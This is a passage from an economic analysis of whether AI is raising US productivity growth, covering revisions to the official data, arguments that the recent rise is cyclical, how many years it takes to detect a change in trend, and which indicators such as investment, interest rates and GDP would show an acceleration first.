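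Revisions of this size are common. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its first-quarter figure from 0.8% to 0.3%. The Bureau later raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. Earlier in the year, it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. The revisions to hours, together with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, raised the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That increase is more than a quarter of the improvement on the previous cycle.

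Economists also disagreed about productivity growth in 2025 before the official figures came out. Brynjolfsson put it at 2.7%, according to Fortune (2026), and argued that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, as the productivity J-curve predicts. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. The two estimates differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than trend growth has risen since 2019.

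TFP has improved less than output per hour. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* reports official estimates that TFP grew 1.0% a year between 2019 and 2025, up from 0.6% in the previous cycle, with a preliminary figure of 0.8% for 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version, which adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

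CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers the rise mostly cyclical. Between 1995 and 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. Since 2022, by contrast, output has grown at about its earlier pace while hours of work have grown much more slowly. CSIS finds the same pattern after the 2009 recession and thinks firms have been shedding surplus workers they kept during the pandemic.

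Growth accounting can't test this explanation. If output keeps growing at the same rate while labour input grows 1.3 points more slowly, as CSIS calculates, then with a labour share of 60%, measured TFP growth rises by about 0.8 points, whether firms let idle workers go or replaced busy ones with machines. Evidence from individual industries is better. After 2021, growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff until then, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where hours or productivity would change.

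*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) does find faster productivity growth in industries that adopted more AI. But it also finds that a few industries account for most of the overall gain and that AI adoption explains little of it. The two studies therefore agree that AI had not yet driven the overall gain. CSIS's industry productivity figures end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the work in software. CSIS's explanation also implies that the rise should soon end, because a firm can let go of surplus workers only once. Growth of 2.1% in the latest year suggests that the rise had not ended by the autumn of 2026.

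### Telling a new trend from a cycle

How long it takes to detect a change depends mainly on its size. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about one percentage point around its trend. Averaging over several years reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of the number of years. For the change to be twice as large as the remaining noise,

years needed = (2 × yearly variation ÷ change in trend)²

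| Change in trend growth | Example | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 1.5% to 2.2%, as since 2019 | About 8 |
| 1.5 points | 1.5% to 3%, as in the 1990s | About 2 |
| 8 points | 2% to 10% | Less than 1 |

The formula treats each year as independent, which is too optimistic. A recovery from a recession can keep productivity growing quickly for several years, so the series should also cover a full business cycle. The current cycle has run for almost seven years, but it includes the pandemic. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks that the rise and fall in measured productivity during the pandemic was mostly spurious, partly because the mix of people at work had changed. Modern AI could also have contributed for only part of the cycle, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

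Economists can do somewhat better with models that assume productivity growth stays in a high or low phase for years and then switches. The Cleveland Fed (2025) reports that its model detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. In early 2025, the model put the probability that the economy had entered a high-growth phase at 41%. A year later, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, still found no strong evidence of a switch in two standard measures of productivity. But they point out that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge, so the lack of strong evidence now does not rule out a later surge.

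Detecting a switch to faster growth does not show that it will last. The revival of the 1990s was real but faded after about a decade. If AI raised growth by one percentage point, economists might need twenty years or more to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. Explosive growth would be easier to recognise, because the growth rate would keep rising instead of settling at a new level.

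### What would change first

If AI research accelerated while the rest of the economy did not, the earliest signs would be in the laboratories' own measures, such as the length of task that AI can complete. Investment would probably change next, because companies need computers and buildings before they can sell more AI services. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that major technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

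That is about 1% of the $70 trillion of American capital in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. If that whole 1% went into American data centres, it could raise information capital's share of the total by nearly a percentage point in one year, before subtracting equipment that wears out. In Nordhaus's data, that share rose by about a tenth of a point a year.

But an investment boom shows what companies expect from AI, and they may be wrong. It also makes GDP harder to interpret. The Economist cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Ovide notes that other economists think AI spending had a minimal effect, because much of the equipment came from abroad. If a company builds a $100 million data centre with $60 million of imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but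 statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $40 million. Construction also raises GDP even if the data centre later turns out not to be useful.

Interest rates could also rise early. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Stanford's rating for real interest rates moved from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker to mild by July 2026. But government borrowing can also raise rates, and markets can react only to an acceleration that investors know about and believe in.

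Computing prices can be hard to interpret during a boom. Better technology lowers the price of each calculation, but a rush to buy chips raises it, so a slower fall in prices could mean either that progress had slowed or that demand had jumped.

Another of the lab's indicators is more closely tied to automation. It traces each dollar spent on electronics through the supply chain and adds up how much goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If computers were increasingly made without people, this share would rise towards 100%, but it has been flat or slightly falling. This suggests that the hardware loop, in which AI helps to make more of its own equipment, still depends on people about as much as before.

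GDP would be one of the last measures to show an acceleration. National accounts value a company's in-house research mostly by what it costs. If a laboratory made twice as many discoveries with the same staff and computers, its recorded investment would stay the same. Better AI would enter GDP when customers paid for it, but statisticians could still miss much of the gain. If a company sold three times as much AI work at a third of the price, its revenue would not change, and measured real output would rise only if statisticians recorded the fall in price.

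A new trend also takes time to recognise. The Cleveland Fed's model took about two years to detect the revival of the 1990s. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress becomes ten times as fast in less time than that, about 17 months.
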